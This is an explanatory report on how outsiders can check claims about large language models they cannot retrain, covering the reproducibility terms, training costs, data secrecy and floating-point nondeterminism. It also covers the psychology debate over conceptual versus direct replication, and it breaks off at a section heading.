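# Conceptual replication of claims about large language models whose training cannot be repeated

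## Repeating, reproducing and replicating a study

In a conceptual replication, a second team tests a scientific claim with an experiment of a different design. Social scientists have used the term for years. It has come up more recently in artificial intelligence research because claims about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be hard to check. The most capable of these programs at any given time, known as frontier models, mostly come from large companies, and researchers outside those companies cannot train one again to see whether a published claim about it holds. They have to use other methods, and their options depend on what goes into making a model and which parts of a study a check leaves unchanged.

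### Making a language model

A language model takes in text and computes which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes whole answers by doing this repeatedly. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which start out random and which training adjusts. The training program has the model predict the next token of an existing text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats the process on more text.

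Developers train large language models in phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Pretraining uses a massive, varied body of text. Many developers now follow it with midtraining, which mixes more code, mathematics and instruction-like text into the general material. Post-training comes last and teaches the model, for instance, to follow instructions, using a dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower in subject. Post-training can itself have several steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 16 billion weights, lists three: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other; and reinforcement learning,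 in which it learns from scores on its own attempts.

A training run is one complete execution of a recipe, which consists of the data, the architecture (the layout of the model's computations), the settings and the procedure. Every run involves chance, because the starting weights are random and the order of the data usually is too. A developer can repeat these random choices by reusing the seed, the number that determines them, but a second run may still differ from the first. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) lists hardware, operating systems and compiler settings among the things that can change what the same experiment produces on a computer.

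Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Most companies keep these to themselves, but some research groups publish them. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included more than 500, at intervals of 1,000 training steps, along with tools for finding which data the model had seen at each step. *SwaFlow* (2026), a research suite from November 2026, includes 386 saved training states and the order of the data. An outsider can test any of these states or resume training from it, and so can rerun part of the process without starting from the beginning.

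### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this outsiders can see varies greatly between models. Users can access a closed model only through its provider's interface, by sending and receiving text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, alter it and look at its internal computations, but its data and training code may still be secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second OLMo family, explains that this difference matters for research because open weights are only the final product of a long development process, and many questions about a model's behaviour concern that process.

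In practice, the line is sharp. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) used official documents to score 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for replicable data or the one for access to training code, while all 14 fully open releases met both. Islam and Zaman point out that this is partly true by construction, because they sorted the releases into the two groups by much the same properties. But the overall scores do not overlap either. The best open-weight release met 10 criteria, and the worst fully open one met 14.

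Fully open models are no longer rare. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released all of the model's training datasets for download in October 2026, along with the training and evaluation code and the major checkpoints. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that outsiders could completely retrain Olmo 3, a recent member of the OLMo line, from what its makers have published. The ordinary ways of checking a result remain available for such models, at least to a team with enough computing power, but most are unavailable for closed models.

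### The parts of a study

"Checking a result" can mean several things. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024; published in *AI Magazine* in 2025), Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar divide a study into six parts and distinguish these meanings by which parts the second study keeps. They took the idea from Gundersen, who describes the scientific method as a cycle of ten steps, and kept the steps that appear in a publication.

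Suppose, for example, a company trains a model and announces that the model can solve school mathematics problems it has not seen.

- The **claim** is that sentence.
- The **design** is the plan for testing it. The company will train on text collected up to a certain date, pose problems that teachers wrote after that date, and count correct final answers.
- The **implementation** is everything the company does to carry out the plan: the actual training text, the code, the chips, the seed, the particular 1,000 problems and the wording of the instructions that go with them.
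- The **outcomes** are the model's 1,000 answers, before anyone has interpreted them.
- The **analysis** turns them into something readable, say 870 correct answers, or 87 per cent, with a breakdown by school year.
- The **conclusion** is the company's judgement that the claim holds.

Training counts as part of the experiment here. Desai and colleagues place planning the data collection and model building under design, and carrying them out under implementation. If only the test of the finished model counted as the experiment, anyone with access to the model could repeat it by posing the same 1,000 problems. That would be enough for some claims but not for this one, because the words "it has not seen" are about the training data, and nobody can confirm them from the answers alone.

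### From repetition to conceptual replication

*Repeatability* means that the same team gets consistent results from the same experiment. The company trains the model again from the same recipe, poses the same problems and again finds a score near 87 per cent. This rules out a fluke but little else. If the test problems had slipped into the training text by mistake, they would be there the second time too, and the score would be just as high. It doesn't help much if someone else runs the same experiment. Desai and colleagues call that "external repeatability" and give it no more weight than a repetition by the original team.

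*Reproducibility* requires outsiders to check whether the original team carried out its experiment correctly. In a dependent reproduction, they work with the original code and data. For example, they might rerun the company's training and search its training text for the 1,000 problems. In an independent reproduction, they write their own version from the published description. Desai and colleagues consider this the stricter check because a team that works through every step itself is more likely to notice a mistake. A study with small technical changes, such as moving the code to a different software library, still counts as a reproduction.

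Their example of what reproduction can uncover is a 2017 study in which Just and colleagues reported that a machine learning program could identify suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91 per cent accuracy. The team shared its code and part of its data. In 2023 Verstynen and Kording found that the scans reserved for testing had influenced which features the program used. The 91 per cent was a large overestimate, and the paper was retracted. Rerunning the code without reading it would have produced the same figure. This fault, called leakage, is common. A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found it in 294 studies across 17 fields.

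In a *direct replication*, another team keeps the claim and the design but changes the implementation on purpose. It might use 1,000 new problems from another country's schools, phrase the instructions differently, or train on a different collection of text from before the cut-off date. If the score collapses, the original result depended on some detail that was not supposed to matter. Desai and colleagues illustrate this with work by Zech and colleagues in 2018 on programs that detect pneumonia in X-rays. The programs did very well on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, with a score of up to 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At other hospitals they did much worse. It turned out that they could tell which hospital an image came from with more than 99.95 per cent accuracy, and had been using that as a clue, because pneumonia was more common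 at some hospitals than at others. (The example does not quite fit the definition, which calls for an independent team. As Desai and colleagues tell it, the same researchers ran both tests.)

In a *conceptual replication*, the second team tests the same claim with a new experiment that should also succeed if the claim is true. The team could change the numbers in problems that the model solves and check whether its answers change as they should. It could also give the model pupils' worked solutions and ask where the first error is. A model that had memorised answers, or that was good at guessing what a test-setter wanted, would probably fail at least one of these tests, even if it had legitimately passed the company's test.

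One illustration is SMOTE, a 2002 technique for data in which one category is rare, such as fraudulent payments among ordinary ones. SMOTE generates artificial examples of the rare category, and many studies reproduced its benefits. In 2007, Van Hulse and colleagues compared methods in a different kind of experiment and found that simply discarding some examples of the common category sometimes worked better. The new designs showed where the claim that SMOTE helps stops being true, but did not overturn it. A qualified result like this is probably more typical than a yes or a no.

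| | Repeatability | Dependent reproducibility | Independent reproducibility | Direct replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | same | different | different | different | different |
| Claim | same | same | same | same | same |
| Design | same | same | same | same | different |
| Implementation | same | same code and data | rewritten from the description | deliberately different | different |
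| Outcomes | same | same | same | different | different |
| Analysis | same | same | same | same or different | same or different |
| Conclusion, if the check succeeds | same | same | same | same | same |

The table follows Desai and colleagues with one change. They give reproducibility a single row and mark its implementation as "same", but in their own account of independent reproduction the second team writes new code, so "same" can only mean "faithful to the same description".

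The border between direct and conceptual replication is also less firm than a table suggests, because it depends on how narrowly somebody specified the design. Switching to another country's textbooks changes the implementation if the company's plan calls for "problems written after the cut-off date", but it changes the design if the plan names one country's final examination. Desai and colleagues do not help much here, since they allow a direct replication to use different "methodologies" as well as different data.

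### Conflicting uses of the words

Other authors use these words differently, sometimes with opposite meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted the literature into groups. Group A makes no distinction between the words. The political scientist Gary King, for example, used "replication" 96 times in one paper, for everything from recomputing a table to more extensive work. Group B1 follows the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to leave their work so that colleagues could rebuild the results with a single command. This group uses "reproduce" for recomputing a result from the original data and code, and "replicate" for reaching the same finding with new data. Group B2 swaps the two meanings. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 workshop paper by Drummond, who gave no justification for it except that he thought it reasonable.

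In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer science, adopted the B2 usage for the badges it puts on papers. Under that usage, a researcher who reran an author's code had "replicated" the result, while much of the rest of science called the same act a reproduction. The ACM later reversed its definitions, as a 2021 update to lgatto's blog post *Reproducible research* notes. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses definitions close to B1. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data.

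Gundersen compared 34 definitions more systematically, coding each on eleven points, such as whether the investigators, the hardware, the data or the interpretation had to be the same. He found reasonable agreement on repeatability, the narrowest term, but on little else. Machine learning researchers use the word "reproducible" even more broadly. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) divide the research that goes under that name into eight topic areas in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*

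Whether a study counts as a reproduction depends on the definition used. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to obtain the results of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code and had succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them. This is independent reproduction as Desai and colleagues define it, but it falls outside the National Academies' definition of reproduction because the code was new.

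One of these disagreements goes beyond labels. Gundersen classes testing a hypothesis with a different experiment as corroboration, not as reproduction or replication. In his view, doing an experiment again increases trust in its conclusion, but only a different experiment adds evidence for the hypothesis. Desai and colleagues reply that corroboration means gathering support for a broader theory, whereas a conceptual replication tests whether one specific hypothesis still holds when the design changes. But Gundersen applies the word to hypotheses as well as theories, so the two sides seem to be describing the same activity and classifying it differently. The rest of this report uses the terms as Desai and colleagues define them.

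### The proposal for foundation models

Desai and colleagues treat large language models as a special case, discussing them as foundation models, meaning models trained on vast datasets with very large amounts of computing power. They argue that reproduction is often impractical or impossible for such models. Much of the training data is proprietary, and most teams could not afford the computation for a dependent reproduction even if the documentation were complete. They also quote the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen's remark that each such model is a one-off. They conclude that conceptual replication should become the primary way of validating claims about these models, and may sometimes be the only way.

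Desai and colleagues name four forms that this can take: tests of how the model behaves, checks of a capability with less data, checks of an architecture in a smaller model, and a full record of the development process. All four appear in a single sentence, without definitions, so some interpretation is necessary. Applied to the company's mathematics claim, they might look like this:

- **Behavioural testing** uses only what the finished model does. Outsiders write new problems, vary old ones and study the replies.
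- **Capability verification on smaller datasets** most plausibly means training on a fraction of the data and seeing whether some ability to solve new problems still appears.
- **Architectural validation at reduced scale** applies where the company credits a feature of the model's architecture. Outsiders build a small model with that feature and one without it, and compare them.
- **Process documentation** is a record of what the company did, including how it kept the test problems out of the training text.

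The last item, documentation, is an odd member of the list because a conceptual replication, as defined above, has to be an experiment, and a record of how a company trained its model is not one. Documentation is better understood as something the other checks need, because without it outsiders cannot know what the original design was or whether theirs differs from it.

Desai and colleagues count public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and similar platforms as existing conceptual replications because their designs differ from the ones developers used while building the models. They mention MMLU, a large multiple-choice test across academic subjects; HELM, which runs many tests on many models; Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard; and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models and vote. Whether a benchmark's design differs depends on the claim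 being tested. If a company bases its announcement on an MMLU score and an outsider runs MMLU again, the design is the same, and the outsider has at most reproduced the test.

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from its ranking of the five kinds of check by scientific rigour. From least to most rigorous, Desai and colleagues list repeatability, dependent reproducibility, independent reproducibility, direct replication and conceptual replication, which they call "the pinnacle of validation efforts". They reason that the more a second study changes, the less likely it is that the result came from some peculiarity of the first. When two checks disagree, they say, the finding from the higher level should generally take precedence, and success at a higher level can stand in for a missing check lower down. A result that another team has replicated directly therefore counts as reliable even if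 nobody can obtain the original dataset to reproduce it.

Not everyone accepts that ranking. If it is right, researchers who cannot retrain a frontier model can still carry out the strongest kind of check and have lost only the weaker ones.

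## Why outsiders cannot repeat a frontier training run

Several obstacles keep outsiders from repeating a frontier training run, and they prevent different kinds of checks. The most obvious obstacle is money. A research group with unlimited funds would still lack the data, and even with the data, it would probably produce a slightly different model.

### The cost of a run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so other people estimate it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost for 41 models, each among the ten trained with the most computation when it was released. It starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, calculates how much value the hardware lost to ageing during the run, and adds the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million, and the cost of frontier runs had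 grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Pricing the chip time at cloud rental rates instead gave nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, but totals about twice as high on average.

Anyone who had to buy the machines would pay much more. The same team estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire. The $40 million covers only power and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up.

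Training costs now seem to be growing faster. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, the research institute where most of that team worked, reports that they were rising by a factor of 3.5 a year as of November. The institute's other figures imply a similar rate. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49 per cent a year, so costs would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year (5 divided by 1.49).

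Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the cost of training single models, in 2023 dollars, that spread the price of the hardware over its useful life. "Operations" here are the additions and multiplications done in training.

| Model | Developer | Released | Operations | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million |
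| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | $700,000 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

Readers can check such figures themselves with a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for rented chips:

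cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100 chips, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the usual number format, but chips reach only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining on a variant of the chip with slower connections, so 35 per cent is a reasonable guess here. One chip then performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the full run takes about 30 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $60 million, not far from the $50 million in the table. Rental prices between $1.50 and $3 would give $45 million to $90 million, and a utilisation of 15 per cent would more than double any of these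 totals.

The estimate for Grok 4 is less secure. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 and got $490 million. A second calculation, based on hardware depreciation, gave the same total, but both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Figures for 2026 models are even rougher. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, assuming three months of training on a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $900 million. Not every leading model is so expensive. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a correction quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

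A rerun also takes months. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile. An outsider who started a rerun on the day a model was released could easily finish after its developer had replaced it.

Cost alone stops most outsiders from running any check that requires retraining the model at full size. These checks are both kinds of reproduction and, for claims about training, direct replication. Cost does not stop the developer from testing repeatability.

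### Secret recipes and missing data

Even with half a billion dollars, an outsider could not train a second Grok 4 unless xAI also shared its training recipe. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, dataset composition and training method from its technical report on the model. Developers of open-weight models disclose more, but usually not enough for an outsider to repeat the training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe, which agrees with Islam and Zaman's scores. Some developers release part of their data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the example of Nvidia, which has released much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models.

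Secrecy rules out a dependent reproduction. It usually prevents an independent reproduction or a direct replication too, because published descriptions of the training leave too much out. A team can fill the gaps with guesses and may well train a good model. But if its results differ from the company's, the team cannot tell whether the company's claim or its own guesses were wrong.

Secrecy also makes repeating a run more expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took only 9.6 per cent of this. The rest went on such things as trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs took 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Without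 the complete recipe, an outsider would have to repeat some of the search that produced it instead of paying only for the final run.

Some developers want to publish their training data but can't, or can't for long, because other people hold rights in it. In 2020 the non-profit group EleutherAI published the Pile, the text collection it later used to train its fully open Pythia models. One part, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish rights holders' organisation. Copies still exist, but a university that wanted to retrain Pythia exactly would have to decide whether it was allowed to use one.

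Collecting the same data a second time rarely works. Site owners edit pages, delete them or start blocking crawlers, and a crawl today picks up a great deal of text that language models wrote. A model trained on a fresh crawl could at best be part of a direct replication. A developer that still has a private copy of the original data can at least repeat its own work, but if no copy survives, nobody can carry out a dependent reproduction.

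### Feedback and repairs

Post-training often relies on data that outsiders cannot collect. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, and some also use customers' reactions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that contact with real uses has become more important now that reinforcement learning dominates training. An outsider could hire people to give new ratings, but those would differ from the originals. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the people hired to compare answers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time.

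Even the original ratings would not entirely suit a second run. People rated answers the model produced at a particular stage of its training, and a retrained model would produce somewhat different answers that nobody has rated. This mismatch makes the developer's own repetition a little less exact. Private feedback also blocks the same outside checks as secret data.

Failures also interrupt training. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and faulty hardware caused most of those. Usually the program restarts from the last checkpoint and loses little progress, but sometimes people have to decide what to do. While training OPT-175B, Meta's engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When the model's predictions suddenly got worse, they went back to an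 earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights.

Google had the same problem with PaLM, described in 2022. The model's predictions suddenly got worse about 20 times during training. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. When they later trained on the skipped text from a different checkpoint, nothing went wrong. The problem apparently came from the combination of that text and the exact state of the weights at that moment. A second run with slightly different weights would probably have problems at other points and need other repairs.

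Nobody plans these repairs, so they belong to a study's implementation, not its design. Unless somebody has kept a full log, they hinder repeatability and dependent reproduction, where the implementation should stay the same. Meta published its logbook for OPT-175B, which is unusual. A direct replication can ignore the repairs because it changes the implementation anyway.

### Rounding on parallel chips

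Even if a company has kept all its data, suffers no hardware failures and starts a second run with the same seed, the weights may come out different. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

Training programs store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep about seven digits in the format they commonly use for running totals, so the discrepancies are much smaller,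 but they occur all the time.

In a training run they add up as follows:

1. The program divides a batch of text among thousands of chips.
2. Each chip computes how every weight should change to make the correct tokens more probable. This is a sum over many tokens, and thousands of small processors on the chip work on it at once. In some programs, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready.
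3. Which processor is ready first depends on tiny differences in timing. The seed has no effect on those, because it fixes only the random choices in the program.
4. The chips combine their sums over the network. The order of these additions depends on the number of chips and the connections between them, so it can change when engineers replace a broken machine or continue with fewer.
5. The program adjusts the weights. In two runs with the same seed, some weights now differ in the last digit.
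6. The next step starts from those weights, so its results differ a little more. Over many thousands of steps the gap can widen until the two models answer the same question differently.

Engineers can prevent this by forcing the additions into a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Google did so for PaLM and reported that training from a given checkpoint always produced exactly the same weights. But this is guaranteed only when the same software runs on the same chips in the same arrangement, a setup an outsider is unlikely to have.

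The effect of rounding is easy to exaggerate. Pham and colleagues isolated the differences that come from software and hardware alone, and found that these changed accuracy by at most 2.9 per cent. They also trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, 16 times and got accuracies from 8.6 to 99.0 per cent. Desai and colleagues, who mention this experiment, call the 16 runs identical in one place but say in another that the runs had different seeds, so the spread does not measure the effect of rounding.

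Rounding prevents only the strictest kind of repetition, in which the second run must end with the same weights. Repeatability requires consistent results, and if the company's mathematics model scored 87 per cent after the first run and 86 after the second, most people would call that consistent. Experiments are needed to find out how much large models from separate runs differ.

### How far "infeasible" is true

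Desai and colleagues call retraining a foundation model "often infeasible", though somebody could do it in several cases.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to train some of their own models twice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a run on the scale of Grok 4 would come to about 5 per cent of that. It would be about 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Nor does each new flagship need a larger final run than the last. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's overall spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute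 than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. But developers have little reason to repeat a run, since it would occupy chips for months and, if it went well, produce a model much like the one they already had. A second run would test only repeatability, but it would show how much of a result was due to chance, which outsiders can't find out from a single model.

For old closed models, missing data is now a bigger obstacle than cost, because the price of computation keeps falling. OPT-175B, which Cottier and colleagues describe as an attempt to replicate GPT-3, took more operations than GPT-3 but cost about a third as much two years later. With the assumptions of the Llama example, GPT-3's own 3.1 × 10²³ operations would now take about 250,000 chip-hours, or $500,000. A university could raise that, but it still could not reproduce GPT-3, because OpenAI has not released the training text. Meta had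 to put together its own collection for OPT-175B.

Better methods also make it cheaper to match an old model, but unlike cheaper chips, they don't make it cheaper to reproduce one, because using them means changing the training recipe. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. DeepSeek V3, for instance, needed a tenth of the computation of Llama 3.

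Secrecy and missing data need not stop outsiders from repeating the training of a fully open model. Lambert's examples of such models include Pythia, OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, estimated that the chip time for its Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights cost about $2.75 million. That is beyond most academic budgets, but a national laboratory or a group of universities could afford it, and smaller models in these families cost far less. It is uncertain how much researchers can learn about a closed frontier model from these models, because they are smaller and their makers used different training recipes.

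### Matching a model with another recipe

Rival companies do not need the original recipe to build a model that can do the same things. Denain and Wu explain why this might cost them much less than it cost the first developer. Rivals can read publications, pick up rumours, study the leading model's behaviour, train on its answers, or take encouragement from knowing that something is possible. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over the periods that Denain and Wu examined, each less than half the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

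It is less clear whether they saved on experiments. A company that needs fewer experiments should put a larger share of its computing into final runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, though much of the difference seems to come from a single video model, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

Developers behind the frontier do catch up quickly in test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months.

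Models with equal scores can still differ in ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that some developers had tuned their models to the public tests or trained on them by accident. According to Interconnects, closed models also tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

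Even a perfect match would confirm only some claims. Suppose a company announces that its new model can find serious flaws in a large piece of software, and a few months later a rival's model trained with a different recipe can do the same. The second model confirms that a language model can do this, so nobody has to take the first company's word for it. The different recipes make the result more convincing, because the skill evidently does not depend on some peculiarity of the first one.

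Many important claims are about one model, though. The company may say that its model learned to find flaws without seeing the answers in training, that a new kind of data made the difference, or that the model refuses to help criminals. The success of the rival's model doesn't test any of these claims, because that model has different weights and was trained on different data. It could have the same skill but lack the safeguards, or it could have learned from answers that the first model never saw.

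If the rival's model could not find the flaws, that would not prove much either. The first company may have exaggerated, or it may have kept secret some ingredient that the rival needed.

A match is also weaker evidence if the second model was trained on the first one's outputs. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. If a model acquires a skill this way, that shows the skill can be passed on, but not that anyone could have developed it without Claude.

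## What a conceptual replication can and cannot establish

Outsiders who cannot retrain a model can still test a claim about it with a different experiment. Psychologists and philosophers of science have argued for years about how much such a test proves. Their dispute is mostly about experiments on people, which others can often repeat, so both sides could compare a changed experiment with a repeat of the original.

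Psychologists use "direct replication" to mean a repeat that stays as close as possible to the original procedure, usually with new participants, whereas Desai and colleagues require deliberate changes to the implementation. Both keep the same design, so most of the arguments carry over.

### The case for changing the design

Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, start from a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. No experiment tests a claim alone, because it also tests the assumption that the procedure captures what the claim is about. If the experiment fails, either the claim or the assumption could be wrong. Repeating the same procedure cannot show which, because it relies on the same assumption. But if several different procedures give the same answer, a fault in one of them is no longer a good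 explanation, because the others would need faults of their own that happened to produce that answer too.

The discovery that light has a finite speed is a historical example of conceptual replication. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io came earlier when Jupiter was closer to the Earth, and concluded that light takes time to travel. He repeated the observations for years, but leading scientists, including the director of the Paris Observatory, continued to offer other explanations. A new method finally persuaded them. In 1729 James Bradley calculated the speed of light from the way the Earth's motion makes stars appear to shift, and got a similar figure. An irregularity in Io's orbit might have misled Rømer, but it could not have affected Bradley's result, which came from observing stars.

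Psychologists have sometimes repeated an experiment's flaw along with the experiment. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate some products, choose between two of them and then rate them again. Ratings of the chosen product rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, apparently because people justify their choices to themselves. Other researchers got the same result for decades, even with monkeys. In 2010 Chen and Risen found a flaw in the design. The participants had sorted themselves into groups by choosing, and their choices revealed preferences that the first ratings had measured only roughly. The ratings could therefore move apart even if nobody had changed their mind, and every faithful repeat had the same flaw.

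James Stoner reported in 1961 that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Many researchers confirmed this using his materials, which happened to favour risk. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni took a different approach and found that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans.

In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, Stroebe and Strack (2014) also argue that psychologists worry too much about failed replications because they focus on phenomena instead of the mechanisms behind them. An effect can recur reliably and still be a poor test of the theory that predicted it. *The role of replication studies in theory building* (Irvine, 2021) gives an example from the history of thermometers. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found that air thermometers gave more consistent readings than mercury ones, but he recognised that this did not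 prove they measured temperature correctly.

Crandall and Sherman consider direct replication essential, and even an ethical duty, when people will use the exact procedure, such as a therapy or a government programme. The same seems true of a company's claim that a safeguard in one of its models blocks dangerous requests. Users rely on that particular safeguard, so evidence that the general idea works in other forms helps them only indirectly.

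### Successes, failures and the published record

A common objection to conceptual replication is that researchers count a success as support for the claim but blame the new method for a failure, so no result counts against the claim. Pashler and Harris raised this problem in 2012, as did Nosek, Spies and Motyl.

Crandall and Sherman reply that people can explain away a failed direct replication too. When repeats of priming studies, in which subtle cues are supposed to change people's behaviour, have failed, researchers have blamed small differences from the original experiment. But Crandall and Sherman admit that the temptation is stronger when the whole design has changed. They recommend trying out the new procedure beforehand, checking during the experiment that it changes what it is supposed to change, and publishing failures. Anyone who blames a failure on some hidden difference should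 test whether that difference matters.

Zwaan, Etz and colleagues (2017) also answer such excuses in *Making Replication Mainstream*. Suppose an effect appears only at a certain time of the semester, with an experimenter in a lab coat. If the original researchers did not know that these conditions mattered, they were no more likely than anyone else to hit on the right combination, and it is hard to see how they could have predicted the effect. The dispute continues in a blog post titled *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?*, which responds to recommendations on laboratory methods that Harmon-Jones and colleagues published in 2025.

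The second objection, from Zwaan and colleagues, is that a long series of published successes could exist even if the effect were not real. Supporters of conceptual replication tend to assume it could not, but small studies sometimes succeed by chance, researchers can try one analysis after another until something works, and journals prefer positive results. Some effects with dozens or even hundreds of successful conceptual replications seemed to disappear when researchers repeated the key experiments or corrected for unpublished failures. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 psychology studies, only 36 per cent of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

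Zwaan and colleagues want researchers to show that a result can be repeated before they test the same idea in other ways. Simons argued in 2014 that other laboratories should do the repeating, so that a peculiarity of the original laboratory cannot explain the effect.

One of Crandall's own papers shows how much the two sides disagree. In 2012 he and his colleagues tested the idea that people who think less carefully express more conservative views. They studied people who had been drinking, people distracted by a listening task, people under time pressure and people told not to think too hard, and all four experiments supported the idea. Crandall and Sherman say the paper would have been weaker if one of the four had been a repeat of another. By Zwaan and colleagues' reasoning, nobody knows whether repeating any of the four would give the same result.

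Research on frontier models resembles other research that Zwaan and colleagues describe as difficult or impossible to repeat, such as studies of natural disasters or studies that follow people for 40 years. They advise researchers in these fields to register their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, to set aside some data for a final test, and to word their conclusions according to the strength of the evidence. Zwaan and colleagues doubt that conceptual replications are worth much without direct ones, whereas Desai and colleagues expect researchers to rely mainly on conceptual replication when nothing else is possible.

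### Whether both experiments test the same thing

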